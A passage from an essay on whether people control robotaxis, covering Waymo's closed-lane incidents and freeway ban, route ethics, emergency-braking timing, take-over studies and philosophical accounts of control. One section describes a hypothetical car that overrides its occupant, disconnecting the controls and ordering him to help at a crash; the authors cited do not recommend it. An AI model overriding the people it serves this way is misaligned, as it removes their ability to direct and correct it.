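The repair did not last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. Officers who hold back traffic are ordering every driver behind them to slow down, and here one had to enforce that order physically.

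Waymo narrowed its cars' operating limits on 6 November to keep them away from closed lanes, according to Tiền Phong. The company had full authority over its fleet and plenty of time by the standards of driving, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November.

On 11 November the DMV amended Waymo's permit to ban its driverless cars from every freeway in California. The department confirmed the amendment in a statement quoted by CBS News and others. It called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents had followed an earlier restriction and attempted repairs. The ban stays until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, although the DMV has no power outside California.

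A ban on all freeways is easier to obey than an instruction to avoid closed lanes, probably because it is much cruder. The car's planner only has to delete certain links from a map to avoid freeways, but to avoid a closed lane, the car needs data about the closure or has to detect it from traffic cones. Waymo filed a further recall over the closed lanes on 19 November, when the remedy was still unfinished, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

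In these episodes, the company controlled the route from day to day, subject to the state's authority. Passengers influenced the company and the state only indirectly, if at all, by complaining or posting a video.

### Is naming the destination enough?

It may not matter that passengers command so little of the route. Taxi passengers have always left it to someone else, and the case for being content with this runs as follows:

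1. A person commands her journey if she settles the parts that matter to her and can leave the rest to others.
2. What matters to most taxi passengers is the destination. They leave the route to the driver, and nobody thinks that they have lost command of their journey.
3. A robotaxi passenger does the same, except that she leaves the route to software.
4. So a robotaxi passenger who names her destination has all the command over her journey that she needs.

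The third premise is weaker than it looks because any limits on a robotaxi passenger's choice of route come from the app. A taxi passenger can take back some of the control she has delegated by asking the driver to avoid a tunnel, and most drivers will agree. A robotaxi passenger may only be able to add a stop that happens to take the car around the tunnel, or cancel the ride. But a company could let her choose from three routes, as satnavs have done for years, so the objection gives no reason to think that automation itself prevents her from choosing.

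A better objection is that the argument covers only the passenger's interests. A route also exposes residents to noise, delays other drivers and endangers people crossing the road, none of whom chose the trip. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued that ordinary traffic situations raise ethical questions that crash dilemmas leave out, partly because cars repeat the same behaviour on a large scale. Routing is one example. Taxi drivers have different habits, and some avoid the street past a school. If a fleet's planner calculates that this street is 20 seconds quicker, it may send every car that way.

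Adding up injuries doesn't settle who should bear them, as the invented routes A and B show. Suppose the one expected injury on A would be to a pedestrian, and the four on B would be to people in cars. With *w* at 12 million minutes for everyone, A's total is 19.2 and B's is 19.8, so the planner chooses A. If the company raises the figure for pedestrians to 20 million because they get nothing from the ride, A's total rises to 20 and the planner switches to B. The expected number of injuries is then higher, but they fall on people who chose to travel by car. Both weightings are defensible, and the passenger's destination is the same under each.

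Sharing out delay raises a similar problem, which the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden examined in *How Unfair Is Optimal Routing?* (2002). In a textbook case, two roads lead to the same place. One always takes 60 minutes. The other takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it, 30 if half do, and so on in proportion. Drivers choosing for themselves all take the second road, since it is never slower, and each spends 60 minutes. A planner in charge of every car would send half of them each way, cutting the average to 45 minutes. But half the passengers would then travel for 30 minutes and the other half for 60, and someone would have to decide who took which road. Robotaxis are probably too small a share of traffic for this to arise on most roads today. If they came to dominate, a passenger who chose only her destination might be sent down the slower road to shorten other people's trips.

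Defenders of the original argument can reply that the roads are public. A car that drives lawfully down a residential street wrongs nobody, whoever chose the route, and residents who object can ask the council to close the street. This reply is strong for a single car but weaker for a fleet, because councils wrote their rules when no single planner could redirect thousands of cars in an afternoon, and because residents can hardly object to an unpublished weighting of routes.

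Giving passengers more command over the route would not help the residents either, and it might make things worse for them, since a passenger in a hurry would often pick route B. A public authority would have to represent the people along the road, but its orders also shift the burden from some people to others. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing the freeways could significantly change the cars' routes and make rides longer or more expensive. Each trip that Waymo now makes on city streets instead takes a car away from the road workers on Route 101 and sends it past people's homes.

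## Avoiding a collision within seconds

A company can take weeks to redraw its map, and even an order to clear an emergency area gives the manufacturer two minutes to pass it on. A child who runs into the road may leave less than two seconds. The argument that no human commands what the car does next goes like this:

1. To command a manoeuvre, a person must be able to order or forbid it at the moment the car makes it.
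2. In an emergency, nobody in the car or linked to it can do that in time.
3. So nobody commands an emergency manoeuvre.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Physics and reaction times mostly determine whether anyone can act in time, but whether command requires acting at that moment is a philosophical question with a less obvious answer.

### How the car produces an emergency stop

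Developers build automated driving systems in different ways, but most systems repeat four steps many times a second:

1. Perception: cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the street. Software picks out the objects in it and estimates where each one is and how fast it is moving.
2. Prediction: the software works out several things that each road user might do over the next few seconds, and how likely each is. A child beside a parked car might stay there or run out.
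3. Trajectory choice: the software compares possible paths and speeds for the car. It scores them for the risk of a collision, for legality and for comfort, and selects the one with the best score.
4. Actuation: the computer sends commands to the brakes and the steering. The brakes then need a moment to build up pressure.

In December 2025, Waymo described using fast and slow models to predict what other road users will do (Jones, 2025, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*). Presumably the fast models matter most in an emergency.

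The penalties that engineers assign to each outcome partly determine when the car brakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they assign a penalty of 1,000 to hitting a child and 20 to a needless hard stop, which can hurt passengers and cause rear-end crashes. If braking would prevent the collision, the car should brake once the chance that the child will run into the road exceeds 20/1,000, or 2%. If engineers raised the penalty for a hard stop to 100, the car would wait until the chance exceeded 10%. If the software had to track the child for another tenth of a second to reach that estimate, a car travelling at 50 km/h would brake 1.4 metres closer to her.

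### Could a person give the order in time?

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry, level street when a child steps out 20 metres ahead and stands still. The car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s², which is hard braking for an ordinary car. These figures and the delays in the table are all assumptions.

At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second. Its stopping distance in metres is 13.9 × delay + 13.9² / (2 × 8), or 13.9 × delay + 12.1.

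| What starts the braking | Delay | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ADS | 0.3 s | 4 m | Stops after about 16 m, 4 m short of the child |
| A person in the car with a brake pedal | 1.0 s | 14 m | Hits the child at about 35 km/h |
| A person elsewhere, over a data link | 1.5 s | 21 m | Hits the child at 50 km/h, before the braking starts |

The last row adds a quarter of a second for the video to reach the person and another quarter for the order to come back. Real connections vary, but even one with no delay would only match the middle row. To stop short of the child, the car must start braking within 0.57 seconds of her appearing.

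Forbidding a manoeuvre is harder still. To stop the car from braking for a plastic bag, a passenger would have to know that the car was about to brake, see that the object was harmless and cancel the braking before it began. By the time she felt the car slow down, she could only cut the braking short.

### What the take-over experiments measured

Researchers have spent years measuring how quickly people can take back control from an automated car. Louw, Merat and Jamson (2015), in *Engaging with highly automated driving*, tested 16 young drivers in a desktop simulator, where their car followed another down the middle lane of a motorway at 67 mph. For a minute at a time, they drove, watched the road while the automation drove, or read aloud from an iPad while it drove. The car in front then changed lane, revealing a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds ahead. At the same moment, the automation switched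 off with a beep, and the participant had to steer round the obstacle.

In a study by Louw and his co-authors, no participant hit the obstacle, but participants took longer to start steering after automation than when they had been driving themselves, and they then swerved more sharply. Watching the road did not remove the delay. The researchers concluded that having been in physical control of the car mattered most. The sample was small, though, and participants met much the same obstacle repeatedly, so they probably learned to expect it.

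Drivers take longer to resume control when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to hand over and resume control without time pressure, while they either monitored the system or read a newspaper. They took much longer than drivers in earlier studies of urgent take-overs, and reading the newspaper made their times longer and more variable. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers advised designers to look at the whole range of times, not just the average.

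The largest collection of results is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total, nearly all in simulators. The studies yielded 520 average take-over times, measured from the warning or the hazard until the person braked, steered or pressed a button.

| Condition | Take-over time |
|---|---|
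| Mean of all 520 averages | 2.72 s |
| Mean in highly urgent situations | 2.25 s |
| Lowest and highest averages | 0.69 s and 19.79 s |
| Effect of holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Effect of having had the eyes closed | 1.19 s longer (few studies) |
| Effect of having taken over once before | 1.00 s shorter |

Even at the fastest of these averages, 0.69 seconds, the car in the example would still hit the child at about 18 km/h. At the urgent average of 2.25 seconds, it would travel 31 metres before braking began.

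Averages also hide the slowest drivers. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), by two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, points out that individuals could have taken far longer than average, and that collisions come from the slow end of the distribution. The researchers had also measured how soon people took over, which is little indication of how well they then drove.

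*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3, links take-over alerts to take-over times about 65% shorter and head-up displays to times about 15% shorter. It also links heavier traffic to faster take-overs, but Zhang and colleagues found that people responded about half a second more slowly with traffic around them, so the effect of traffic remains uncertain.

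These experiments bear only indirectly on Levels 4 and 5, because most imitate Level 3, where a person provides the fallback. A Level 4 passenger may be asleep in the back, with no pedals and no warning, so she would probably react more slowly than the participants did. But she might only have to press a stop button, which takes less time than working out how to steer round an obstacle. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, participants took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign.

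A slow response also has different consequences at Level 3 and Level 4. At Level 3 it can cause a crash, because the car depends on the person. At Level 4 the car can brake while the passenger is still looking up from her phone, so her slowness limits her command without making the ride more dangerous. The claim that nobody can intervene in time therefore rests more on the arithmetic than on the experiments, and the arithmetic is convincing as long as the child appears 20 metres away and the car is travelling at 50 km/h.

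### How well the cars avoid crashes

If people can't brake in time, much depends on how well the machine does it. The most extensive current figures come from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in them. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

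| Type of crash | Waymo's estimate of the reduction |
|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% (7 crashes, against 93 expected) |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% (9 crashes, against 65 expected) |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 48% (88 crashes, against 169 expected) |

The front-to-rear figure is the weakest, perhaps because a car that brakes well can still be hit from behind.

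Waymo has tried to make the comparison fair. It adjusts the figures for human drivers to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, using a national estimate of crashes not reported to the police, which makes its own cars look better. It made no such adjustment for serious injuries. The company uses crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and publishes a list of them so that outsiders can repeat the analysis. It concedes that no perfect comparison exists.

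The human benchmark excludes freeways, so we can't use it to compare the cars with human drivers there. Crash rates also omit dangerous driving that hurts nobody. For example, a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without touching a child does not add to the injury figures. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

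The average driver is also fairly easy to outperform, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. In an older simulation described by The Robot Report, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with either its own system or a model of an attentive human. The model human prevented 62% of the collisions and Waymo's system prevented 75%. Waymo ran this comparison too, but a smaller gap against an attentive driver is plausible. Much of the system's advantage on the road may come from never being distracted.

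None of these figures isolates the effect of emergency braking. A car can hit fewer people because it brakes sooner or because it was already going more slowly, and the crash rate looks the same either way. The difference matters for human command because people have far more time to decide how fast a car should go than when it should brake.

### Decisions made before the emergency

In the example with the child, a lower speed limit would have given the person elsewhere time to command the stop. At 30 km/h instead of 50, the car would stop in about 7 metres with the ADS braking after 0.3 seconds. Even with the person's delay of 1.5 seconds, it would stop in about 17 metres, 3 metres short of the child.

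Wider spacing also gives the car more time to respond. If a child runs at 3 metres a second, an extra metre of clearance from the parked vehicles gives the car another third of a second before she reaches its path. That is slightly more than the delay assumed for the ADS.

People can set speeds and clearances months in advance, through traffic law, company policy or the software's parameters. A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how much those choices can matter. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes how a Waymo dropped off a passenger at a school at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026 and drove away empty along 24th Street at 17 mph. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane, went round its front and crossed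 quickly from behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

The car had no passenger to give an order. After the collision, a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later sent the car directions to the side of the road.

The NTSB did not publish an impact speed. Waymo put it at under 6 mph in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) and said that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model, which the company describes as peer-reviewed, but the post doesn't show the calculation. If both the car and the human braked at 8 m/s², the human starting to brake about a quarter of a second later would account for the difference. That delay is believable, and braking that much earlier greatly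 reduces the force of the impact.

The same numbers also suggest that a slightly slower car would not have touched her. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every metre. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6, and 17² − 6² is 253, or about 15.9². A car that began braking at the same spot from 15.9 mph or less would therefore have stopped before reaching her, whatever the braking force, as long as it was the same in both cases.

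About 40 feet before the point of impact, the car left a school zone and the speed limit rose from 15 mph to 25 mph. On this rough calculation, a rule that kept the car at 15 mph for a few more car lengths would have prevented the contact. The calculation treats the girl as standing still and relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed, so it can't establish what would have happened. The city could have drawn the zone differently, and Waymo could have programmed its cars to stay at 15 mph near a school at drop-off time.

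The federal regulator, NHTSA, is pursuing the same question. In the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened its investigation, the agency asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. It plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones and on neighbouring streets. A finding that they should drive more slowly there would affect thousands of later trips. Other people have to adjust their own behaviour instead. Education Week (2026) reports that one school district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop, an instruction the district can enforce.

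A defender of the argument against command can accept all of this and reply that the argument was about the manoeuvre. Setting a speed limit influences whether a collision happens, but nobody ordered the Waymo to brake when it did. If it braked at 8 m/s², it began only about 3 metres from the girl, too close for a human order to make any difference. This reply is correct, but it leaves the argument with a narrower conclusion than it seemed to have, because several people could have made the braking unnecessary even if nobody commanded it.

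### The driver coasting downhill

The other way to resist the argument is to deny that command requires a timely order. In 1978 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he doesn't touch the controls. Frankfurt held that the driver is still guiding the car, because "he was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, defends this idea as the basis of a theory of action and calls guidance a passive form of control.

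If Frankfurt is right, a person can control a movement without causing it. A passenger might then guide a robotaxi for a whole trip without saying a word, as long as she was satisfied with the trip and could have stopped the car.

The philosopher Alfred Mele objected that the coasting driver is less passive than he looks. The driver must want or intend the car to coast, or there would be nothing for him to be satisfied with, and it is natural to say that the car goes on coasting because he wants it to. Di Nucci replied that the driver may only intend to get home, and that he lets the car coast because it serves that purpose, without forming any intention about coasting. This disagreement matters for the passenger, who intends to reach the station but has no intentions about brake pressure. That lack might be enough to rule out control on Mele's view, whereas on Di Nucci's her control depends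 on whether she could intervene.

A sleeping passenger cannot intervene effectively, and she is not prepared to, since she doesn't know what the car is doing. If Frankfurt's driver were asleep at the wheel, few people would say that he was guiding the car, even if it rolled safely to the bottom of the hill.

An alert passenger with a stop button is a closer match, but only for some decisions. If the car drifts towards a row of traffic cones over ten seconds, she has time to judge the drift and stop the car, so her not pressing the button until then suggests some acceptance of what the car is doing. If a child runs out, she may be just as willing to act, but the button cannot stop the car in time. She then meets Frankfurt's first condition, being prepared to intervene, but not his second, being able to do so effectively.

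The example of the coasting driver shows that a person can be in control without giving any orders. But the argument only required that a person be *able* to give one, and Frankfurt required almost the same thing, so the example weakens the argument less than it first seems to.

A ship's master remains in command while asleep, even though he cannot forbid a sudden turn of the wheel. An officer makes the turn on his behalf. If a person can command through someone else's judgement, we need to know whether a person can also command through a machine.

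### Delegating the brakes

People often fear that automation takes control away from them, although they introduced it to get more control over the task. Di Nucci (2020), in *The Control Paradox*, gives this tension its name. His chapter titles distinguish controlling something from having control of it, and delegating control from ceding or losing it, as the contents list of Di Nucci, in *The Control Paradox*, shows. Applied to driving, the case for delegation would run as follows:

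1. What a person wants to control in an emergency is the outcome, such as whether the child is hurt.
2. She has more control over an outcome if she can do more to bring about the one that she wants.
3. An ADS that brakes sooner than she can makes the outcome she wants more likely.
4. So by handing the braking to the ADS, she gains control over what matters to her.

The worked example supports the third step. The person who insists on braking for herself hits the child at 35 km/h, while the person who leaves the braking to the ADS doesn't hit the child. It would be odd to say that the first person had more control over the collision because her foot was on the pedal.

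One objection is that people can get what they want without controlling it. A patient under general anaesthetic is more likely to survive an operation if a surgeon performs it than if she tries to do it herself, but the patient doesn't control the incisions. We can test whether a person controls something by asking what would happen if she wanted something else. If a passenger would rather the car swerved into a hedge, it will still brake in a straight line. The car's behaviour usually matches her wishes because nearly everybody wants it to miss the child.

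A person who delegates a task also normally has some way to take it back. The master can leave new orders the next night or relieve the officer of duty. In Di Nucci's earlier account, guidance depends on being able to make adjustments. A passenger can't adjust the braking before or during an emergency, and can only choose another way to travel next time.

The operating company has a stronger claim to have delegated. It chose the system, can test it, and can change the software or withdraw the cars if it dislikes the results. If Waymo's figures are right, the company has much more influence over how many pedestrians its cars injure than it would have with average human drivers at the wheel. But control over the injury rate does not let the company decide what happens to one particular girl on 24th Street, who did not delegate anything to anyone.

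Delegation can give someone more control over the outcome but less over the manoeuvre. Whether this counts as command depends on how the person gave the instruction and whether the machine follows it. This raises questions about standing orders and how well a machine responds to human reasons.

### Letting the machine have the final say

Billings thought that the human operator must be in command. The Japanese engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that this should not hold in every situation, because a person with final authority sometimes cannot use it in time.

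Inagaki's best-known example is a jet that loses an engine during take-off. The crew can abandon the take-off until the aircraft reaches a speed known as V1. Beyond V1 there may not be enough runway left to stop, so they normally have to continue. If the warning comes just before V1, the pilot has to decide within a second or two whether it is genuine and what to do. Inagaki modelled this choice mathematically and found that whether the human or the computer should make it depends on the time left and the warning's reliability. He therefore proposed that authority should move between them as the situation changes.

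Inagaki and his colleagues also suggested an extra step between levels 6 and 7 of Sheridan's scale. At this step, the computer tells the person what it is about to do and then does it, without waiting for a veto. A robotaxi that announced "braking for a pedestrian" as it braked would come close to this. The passenger would understand why the car braked, but the announcement would give her no chance to stop it.

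Two existing technologies offer precedents. Automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. American F-16 fighters have an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona. Its designers made it wait until almost the last moment so that it would not interfere with pilots flying low on purpose.

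These precedents give good support for letting a machine act without an order, but less for giving it the final decision. A conscious F-16 pilot can cancel the recovery, and in many cars the driver can override the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator. In both cases, a person was also in charge until the machine intervened. At Level 4 the ADS was already driving, so it isn't making up for a human lapse, and if it fails to detect the child, no attentive driver is there to notice.

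Letting a passenger cancel an emergency stop would probably do more harm than good, because she would rarely have time to use that power well and might use it out of panic. But an ADS can also be wrong for longer than a second. When a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade drove through freeway roadworks, he had ample time to see that something was wrong. Inagaki's reasoning supports leaving the decision to the machine when time is short and its judgement is reliable, and neither was true of that ride. A design based on this reasoning would not let a passenger cancel the braking for a child, but it would let her, or someone with a better view of the road ahead, prevent the car from driving on towards the cones.

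## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Nobody can order or cancel an emergency stop in time, but the power to step in may not be the only kind of control that matters. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person can control what she does even when she could not have done anything else.

Fischer and Ravizza imagined a learner driver, Sally, steering a dual-control car to the right. Her instructor is happy with that, but would have used the second set of controls to turn the car right if Sally had tried to go any other way. Fischer and Ravizza held that Sally has *guidance control*, because she actually steers the car round the corner. She lacks *regulative control*, the power to choose between that course and another. In their view, moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

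Sally, unlike Frankfurt's coasting driver, can't change where the car goes, so Fischer and Ravizza's version of guidance better fits a machine that brakes before anyone can object. But Sally has her hands on the wheel, and nobody in a robotaxi does. We need to know what makes the turn Sally's, and whether anything similar can hold between a person and a machine.

### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza answered that the turn came from the right kind of process, which they called a mechanism. Sally's mechanism is ordinary practical reasoning. If a seizure had jerked her arms to the right, the car would have followed the same path, but she would not have controlled it.

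The difference lies in what each process would have done in other circumstances. If a pedestrian had stepped out, Sally would probably have seen a reason to brake and acted on it, whereas a seizure would have carried on regardless. (This comparison looks only at Sally's own process and ignores what the instructor would do.) Responsiveness to reasons has two parts:

- Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons. It must follow a pattern that other people can understand, and the reasons must include some moral ones. A driver who saw a reason to brake for pedestrians in red coats but not in blue ones would fail.
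- Reactivity is the capacity to act on those reasons. Fischer and Ravizza asked for less here. The mechanism need only lead the person to act on a good reason in at least one possible situation.

They also required the mechanism to be the person's own, meaning that she has accepted responsibility for acting on it. An ADS might brake for pedestrians more reliably than Sally, but it can't accept responsibility for anything, so it can't simply take her place.

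### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, got round this by proposing to treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. Fischer and Ravizza had mainly considered what goes on in one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven called the resulting relation meaningful human control. The phrase came from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it stood for the principle that people, not computers, should control decisions about lethal operations and be responsible for them.

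The relation has two conditions:

- Tracking: the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- Tracing: the design must make it possible to trace what the system does to "at least one human along the chain of design and operation".

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) makes the tracking and tracing conditions more exact. To satisfy tracking, the system's behaviour must vary with people's reasons. Tracing requires a person who understands what the system can do and appreciates her moral responsibility for what it does.

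"System" here includes the car, the people involved, the road, the signs and the law. A car that stops at a red light is therefore responding to the reasons of traffic engineers who are not present.

### Near and distant reasons

Engineers usually mean something less demanding by "control". Mecacci and Santoni de Sio paraphrased Michon's three levels of driving as the view that a person controls a car to the extent that it responds to her plans, manoeuvres or operations. They saw two drawbacks. On this view, software can be in control, although only people can answer for a crash. A person can also count as in control while "holding very loose reins". For example, a robotaxi passenger who chooses a station as the destination would have strategic control of the car, regardless of how it drove around cyclists on the way.

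They wanted tracking to cover a wider range of reasons, and arranged these by how closely each bears on the car's behaviour. When a car turns right off a motorway, the reasons run from distant to near:

- a value, such as the safety of everyone on the road;
- a norm, such as the speed limit on the slip road;
- a plan, such as going home;
- an intention, such as steering right now.

Distant reasons usually come earlier and are more complex, and they affect the car only through nearer ones. For example, a plan to go home affects the car only through intentions to make particular turns. Reasons are ordered relative to one another, so a delay doesn't change their order. If someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, the vehicle may respond 14 minutes later, but her intention is still the reason closest to its movement.

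If control means responsiveness to human reasons, people can control emergency braking even when an engineer decided a year earlier how the car would brake. The test is whether the car would have braked differently if people had wanted something different.

If control means responsiveness to human reasons, more automation can increase human control. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car would have braked if he had pressed the pedal, so it tracked his most immediate intentions. But he also planned to arrive safely, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio pointed out that the car was not designed to act on that plan when he failed to. If it had detected that he wasn't responding and stopped in the emergency lane, it would have taken over more of the driving and responded better to his reasons.

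### One trip behind a cyclist

Most of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's examples involve a driver, so this invented example applies their account to a Level 4 trip. A passenger is late for a train. Her robotaxi comes up behind a cyclist riding at 13 km/h on a street with a 30 km/h limit. The law requires cars to leave 1.5 metres when they pass a cyclist, and there is room for that. The operating company is more cautious and has set its cars to leave 2 metres, but there isn't room for that until the street widens 600 metres ahead. Waiting until then delays the passenger by about a minute and a half. The cyclist doesn't like having a car behind her and waves it past.

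| Person | Reason | Position on the scale | Does the car track it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor | Make the street safe | Norm: the 30 km/h limit | Yes; if the council changed the limit, the car would change its speed |
| Company manager | Avoid injuries and bad publicity | Company rule, between a norm and a plan | Yes; at 1.5 metres the car would pass straight away |
| Passenger | Catch her train | Plan | Only the destination; the car would drive the same way if she had an hour to spare |
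| Cyclist | Get the car away from her back wheel | Intention | Partly; the car detects her position but may not understand the wave |

The car tracks the reasons of two people who are not on the street better than those of the two people who are. This isn't necessarily a fault, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio observe that people who take a bus or a taxi also plan to reach a place without forming intentions about speed. But the passenger's plan includes getting there in a hurry, and she would at least have told a taxi driver that.

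When reasons conflict, a car needs some way to rank them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate this with a simple scheme in which the car discards any reason that conflicts with a more distant one, then follows the nearest reason that remains. On the trip to the station, the speed limit overrides any wish to go faster, which seems right. The company's rule also overrides the wishes of the passenger and the cyclist, who both want the car to pass, even though passing would be lawful. This seems wrong, and it happens because the scheme ranks reasons by their distance from the car's behaviour rather than by their importance.

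Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's story of John shows that such a ranking could lead a car to override its occupant. John is being driven home at night when his car reaches the scene of a crash. He knows he ought to stop and help but doesn't want to, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects the steering and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because it ranks the duty to rescue above his plan. The two philosophers don't recommend such a car. They accept that a different scheme could favour individual freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

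A more defensible ranking for the trip to the station would start with the law, since everyone on the street has at least some say in it. Within the law, the cyclist's safety should come before the passenger's train, because only the passenger chose the ride. The company's caution should count only as far as it protects somebody. The car should wait if the company's engineers know that the sensors can misjudge a gap by half a metre, because the 2-metre rule then protects the cyclist, but it should pass if the rule exists only to avoid complaints.

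### Who passes the tracing test without a driver

In a car that a person sometimes drives, tracing tends to fail because knowledge and responsibility belong to different parties. The manufacturer knows the system's limits but uses its terms and conditions to shift responsibility to the driver, who accepts it while overestimating what the car can do. A Level 4 car has no driver to blame, and its passenger meets neither condition for tracing. She doesn't know how the car assesses a gap, and she has no reason to think she is responsible for its decisions.

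The same split between understanding and responsibility can appear inside the company. An engineer may understand the software that measures gaps but regard the cars' conduct as management's responsibility, while an executive may accept responsibility for the whole fleet without knowing what the cars will do at a particular junction. Waymo's Safety Board, which decided on the roadworks recall, seems likely to have combined the two because it had the reports and the power to act on them. But the repair didn't last, which suggests that even the best-informed people at the company understood only part of what the system could do.

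In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) at Delft University of Technology describe a method for scoring tracing. It rates four things from 0 to 5: whether anyone or anything exerts operational control, how far a human is involved, how well that person understands the system, and how well they understand their moral responsibility for it. For each item, the assessor takes the highest score that any person achieves. The final score is the lowest of the four. When the researchers applied the method to a car that either a human or a computer could drive, the scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the final score was 2. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements of drivers.

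This method could give a Level 4 company too much credit. Suppose operational control scores 5 and human involvement scores 4. An engineer scores 4 for understanding the system and 2 for understanding her responsibility, while an executive scores 2 and 5. The method uses the engineer's 4 and the executive's 5, so the final score is 4. But tracing requires one person with both kinds of understanding, and each of these people scores only 2 on one of them. A fairer method would find each person's lower score and use the higher of those, which gives 2.

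### What the driver studies found

The scoring method came out of a Delft project in which engineers, philosophers and psychologists worked together from 2017 to 2021. Much of the project's research with people was exploratory. In a focus group, 11 Dutch driving examiners said that nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure that drivers understood the assistance systems in their cars. In a preliminary study of personality with 103 participants, extraverts tended to report more experience with automated driving. In a questionnaire with 120 participants, trust in automated driving was much the same across personalities.

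The researchers planned a large simulator study, but because of the pandemic they ran two trials, each with one of the lead researchers as the only participant. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that they had applied the framework mostly in desk research and simulations. They also report that drivers don't always do what they intend. An ADS could therefore track a person's reasons imperfectly and still do better than the person would at the wheel.

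In May 2026, George, Suryana and colleagues reported the most direct test with drivers in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They argued that earlier assessments had relied on crash analyses, or on interviews whose questions were not designed to measure such control. They put 24 drivers aged 23 to 36, mostly from their own university, in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a rural road. Its speed was fixed at 50 km/h, and participants could only steer.

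Each participant drove once manually and eight times with automated steering. In half of the automated drives, the driver and the system applied force to the wheel at the same time. In the other half, the system gave way whenever the driver pushed hard enough. Every automated drive included a silent failure, in which the car steered towards a motorcyclist and would hit him unless the driver corrected the steering. Afterwards the participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10.

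The researchers predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they rated the drive, and the data supported one of them. The more the driver and the system steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. This result had a p-value of 0.001, which is low enough to remain significant after even a strict correction for running 15 tests. A second link was statistically significant but was the opposite of what the researchers predicted, since drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure felt more in control. Its p-value of 0.014 would not remain significant after the same correction, so the link may be due to chance. With so few participants, the study could also have missed real links.

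The one successful prediction gives reason to doubt that tracking can be measured by asking people. The system in the simulator followed a pre-recorded path with fixed settings, so it did not understand any driver. A driver could feel understood simply because the path happened to suit her. As George and colleagues say, feeling in control doesn't show that a system meets the conditions.

The Delft project's driver research and the 2026 experiment both studied drivers, and the experiment used partial automation. Those drivers had intentions about steering that the car could follow or resist. A Level 4 passenger has none, so we can learn nothing about her from forces on a steering wheel. The warning about feelings also applies to passengers, because one may give a smooth ride five stars even if the car responded to nothing she wanted except her destination.

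### Testing whether a model responds to reasons
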